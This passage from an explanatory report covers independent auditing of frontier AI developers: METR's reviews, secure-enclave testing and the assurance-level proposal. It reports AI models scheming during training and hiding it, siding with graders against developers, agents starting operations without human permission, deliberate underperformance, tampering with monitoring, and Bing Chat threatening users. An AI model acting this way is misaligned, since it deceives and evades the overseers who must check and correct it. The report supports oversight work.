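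An employer can have good legal reasons to keep such details private, but OpenAI's silence leaves other employees guessing about what they may tell an evaluator. California's new whistleblower rules don't list private evaluators among the people employees can safely tell. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with their recommendations and admitted outside assessors in November, so the dismissals didn't lead it to drop that promise. Those assessors will still learn less if staff are afraid to speak to them.

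### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay explaining his decision, which thezvi quotes at length, Robinson argued that people should look deeper than particular rules or laws, to the culture of the companies. He wrote that frontier developers need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and planning that one human error can't lead to disaster. In three and a half years he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

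Robinson also called for new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. Robinson's central criticism is that AI companies have not adopted enough of other industries' safety engineering. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called this criticism "substantial and correct". thezvi concludes more broadly that people determined to game a rule will always find a way.

OpenAI's missed 30-minute deadline in September supports Robinson's argument, because the company missed it despite having a written rule and a working alarm. His argument applies less to promises that require no judgment. Anyone could see that xAI had missed its deadline for a safety framework without knowing anything about the company's culture. Culture matters most for promises like OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because the people applying them decide what they mean, and an outsider has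 to talk to those people to learn how they decide.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much a developer can let an evaluator see. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The review ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training methods, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, and two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently and collected data for it. According to METR, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

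Anthropic had estimated in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. With this access, METR estimated 1.9 times, because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR was also free to discount what staff told it, and it treated informal Slack polls, in which employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, as very weak evidence. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

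The public can't retrace most of this reasoning. The agreement let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been redacted and that its conclusions depended on that material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

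That is a plausible reason for keeping the details from the public, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic alone should decide what to remove. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full report without publishing it.

METR takes no payment for this work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that it is funded by donations, though developers supply access and free use of their models. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

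In early 2026, METR spent a month assessing whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but couldn't make them hard to shut down. None of the companies could veto the public report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships had affected its choices. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it objected to relatively few redactions.

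### Six days at OpenAI and a blind test of Gemini

METR had far less time at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on the company's premises for a total of six days. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the investigators reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

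Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that this gap matters a great deal because a model may start scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it, so that tests of the finished model find nothing. In one scenario, Apollo tested two versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training. The later version sided with the grader against the developers' preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for the earlier one. Apollo wants outsiders to test such intermediate versions, read the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer would have reason to worry about its trade secrets, but the work could run alongside training without delaying a release.

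Government institutes also test models, usually with a narrower purpose. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026 with private questions meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, ran a separate test of the same model. Evaluators normally have to send their questions through the developer's API, which lets the developer see them and perhaps train the next model on them. Google and the evaluators avoided this by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner can't read. Both sides approved the code first. Google then loaded its encrypted model, and the evaluator loaded its encrypted questions, so neither could see the other's material. In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

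The method has limits. Google ran the enclave on its own cloud and signed the report certifying that it was secure. AVERI also couldn't see some of Google's code. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that fit on one chip, so the results don't show that the method works for the largest models. The evaluators tested the model's answers and didn't examine how Google decides what to release. The public learned how the test worked, but Google and its partners published no safety score for the model.

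AVERI took no payment from Google. It refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models. Public funding makes a government institute more independent, but the institute still needs the developer's cooperation unless a law requires access. The British and American institutes have seen more in some of their tests, including internal documents and models' written reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests revealed safety problems that developers fixed before release.

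### Which commitments can outsiders check?

The evidence an outsider needs depends on the promise. The commitments below are of kinds that developers have made or that partners have accepted.

| Commitment | Evidence needed | What an outsider could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | Public documents | Whether staff follow it |
| Publish a safety report by the day of release | Public documents | Tests the company left out |
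| Keep a public model from giving dangerous help | Ordinary access to the model | Attacks nobody has tried |
| Rate a model correctly against a capability threshold | Access to a version that doesn't refuse, and to its reasoning | A model that underperforms on purpose |
| Give a safety team a set share of computing power | Internal records of chips and their use | Chips missing from the records |
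| Protect weights from theft | Internal security records and attempts to break in | An undetected theft |
| Release nothing without review | Internal approvals and a list of all releases | Releases missing from the list |
| Keep a customer's use within agreed limits | The customer's or host's logs | What people did with the answers |

Public documents are enough to show that a company missed a deadline, but they are much weaker evidence of what it does internally. That is why Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledges measured disclosure rather than compliance.

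An outsider with access to a model can prove a failure more easily than the absence of failures. One explicit conversation with FoloToy's bear showed that its safeguards could fail, but even a thousand harmless ones wouldn't have shown that they always worked. Evaluators therefore have to report how hard they looked for failures. Testing a model can't show whether a company kept its commitments about how it makes decisions, because a model released without review may give the same answers as one that passed.

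### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for gaining access to internal records. Brundage, the lead author, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. It says both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that would probably get more work if developers adopted the plan, though others work at universities and policy institutes.

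The paper recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the danger. The company may protect its best-known product well but give a customer a version with fewer safeguards, or store a copy in the customer's data centre. It may also change a filter a week after the audit, so an audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change.

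The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, some internal information, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
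| AAL-2 | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, decision records, samples of training logs, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
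| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and in standard methods. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Their cost estimates are loose, but $1 million is a small sum for developers that earn billions of dollars a year, so money is probably not their main obstacle.

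METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's longer review this autumn had some features of AAL-2, including internal records and staff interviews. But it addressed one question about the speed of research and didn't check whether Anthropic had kept its commitments in general.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what the company withheld.

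Auditors would protect secrets by working on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, under contracts with penalties for leaks. Different team members could see different parts of the evidence. METR already does something similar, and its February post describes six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). The strictest level limits information about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename.

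Outside evaluators faced large practical obstacles when the paper appeared. Most had only the access that ordinary users have. Their contracts were secret and varied, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Most assessments covered one model at one point in time. The field also lacked agreed standards, and auditors need a definite standard to judge a company against.

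### Auditing "no release without review"

Brundage and colleagues give a sample finding for AAL-2 in which the auditor confirms that the company followed its "release gate" for a particular deployment. Confirming this takes more than a signed approval. For a rule as simple as "no release without review", an auditor would need:

1. The exact rule in force on the day, including whether a small trial counts as a release and whose approval it requires.
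2. A complete list of models that people outside the company could use, drawn from server records instead of a list compiled for the audit.
3. The approval itself, with its date, its conditions and the test results that the reviewers had in front of them.
4. Proof that the reviewed model is the one that went out. An auditor can compare file hashes, short codes calculated from the weights that change if the file changes.
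5. The time at which the first outside user reached the model, which must be later than the approval.
6. Interviews with the people who reviewed the model and those who launched it, in case someone knows of a release that the records omit.

A complete list of releases, including small trials, matters most. Suppose a developer made 200 releases in a year and one skipped review. An auditor who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of picking it. If five skipped review, the chance of catching at least one is about 41%. Comparing all 200 with the approvals would catch every case, provided the list is complete.

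When a partner hosts the model, the developer's own records can show no violation even though the partner has broken the rule. In Microsoft's Indian test of GPT-4, OpenAI's files could have shown when it shared the model with Microsoft and when the joint safety board reviewed it, but not necessarily that some Bing users in India had been talking to the model in the meantime. To find that out, an auditor would have needed Microsoft's record of which model each trial used, when the trial began and how many people were in it.

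The auditor would also need to know what the partner changed. If Microsoft retrained the model, its hash would no longer match the reviewed version's, and the rule would have to specify whether the new version needed its own review. If Microsoft only changed the filters around the model, the hash would still match even though users faced a different risk, so the auditor would need the filter settings too.

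The auditing proposal doesn't cover companies that only host or build on other developers' models, so a developer would have to write the auditor's right to see these records into its contract with the host. A cloud company might agree if the auditor saw only dates, versions and settings, because those reveal nothing about what its customers wrote. On a closed military network, the auditor would also need security clearance and the government's permission.

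Even if the dates match perfectly, they prove only that a review came before the launch. The joint board approved the public launch of Bing Chat, which then threatened users. To judge the quality of a review, an auditor would have to read the evidence the reviewers had and ask why it satisfied them.

### Objections to auditing

Auditors may go easy on the companies they depend on. The auditing paper cites Enron and Wirecard, whose accountants failed to stop major frauds, and Boeing's 737 MAX, where too much self-certification contributed to disaster. METR's admission about its four-company review shows that dependence can affect even an evaluator that takes no fees, because it needs to be invited back. Brundage has suggested a rule that developers may pay for audits but not choose the auditor, or that the industry pay into a common fund. Such a rule would reduce the problem only if the developer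 also had to let the chosen auditor in. He and his co-authors also want a public body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary.

Developers can point to the security risk, since a spy could bribe or hack any outsider with access to weights or training methods. Enclaves and work on the developer's premises reduce this risk but don't remove it. However, auditors don't need the most dangerous secrets to check many commitments. To check whether a review preceded a release, for example, an auditor needs to see dates and decisions and doesn't need the weights. The dismissals at OpenAI show that leaks to evaluators can also cause disputes between a company and its staff. A written list of what employees may share would protect both.

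The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. An audit that checks a company against its own framework has the same weakness as California's law, since a vague promise is easy to keep. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests, look for unexpected failures and compare the company with the best practice elsewhere. That helps with a voluntary audit, but when the law requires an audit, the company may insist that the auditor check only what the law requires.

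There may also be too few people who can do the work. Three investigators studied one incident at OpenAI and had time for only part of it. Auditing firms could hire specialists for each job and automate routine checks, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Robinson's essay points to another source of staff, people who have inspected airlines or nuclear plants. They know how to examine release decisions, alarms and reports of near misses. They could notice on their own that an approval was dated after the launch, but they would need help from AI researchers to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities.

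### Illinois's audit law

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. MINT Research describes these as compliance audits and reports that developers must publish a high-level summary of each. The White House accord of September 2026 does not require a summary, but its signatories agreed to hire auditors a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect.

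SB 315 requires developers to be audited, but the word "commission" suggests that the developer picks and pays the auditor. If so, the bill does less to make the auditor independent. Carly Tryens of AVERI, which endorsed the bill, argues that rules of this kind require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She also argues that lawmakers should require deep access.

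The law does not appear to apply to partners directly. According to MINT Research, the audit requirement applies to developers, so a toymaker or cloud host that trains no frontier model would not need an audit. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and also host other companies' models. Even if they count as frontier developers, it is unclear whether an auditor would examine how they run a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

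An audit of the developer could still reveal something about its partners. If OpenAI promised that no partner would release a model without review, an auditor could reasonably ask how OpenAI knows its partners comply. To answer, OpenAI would need either the partner's records or a contract entitling it to them. MINT Research's account describes nothing that obliges the partner to provide either, so a developer would have to negotiate for the records before handing over the model.
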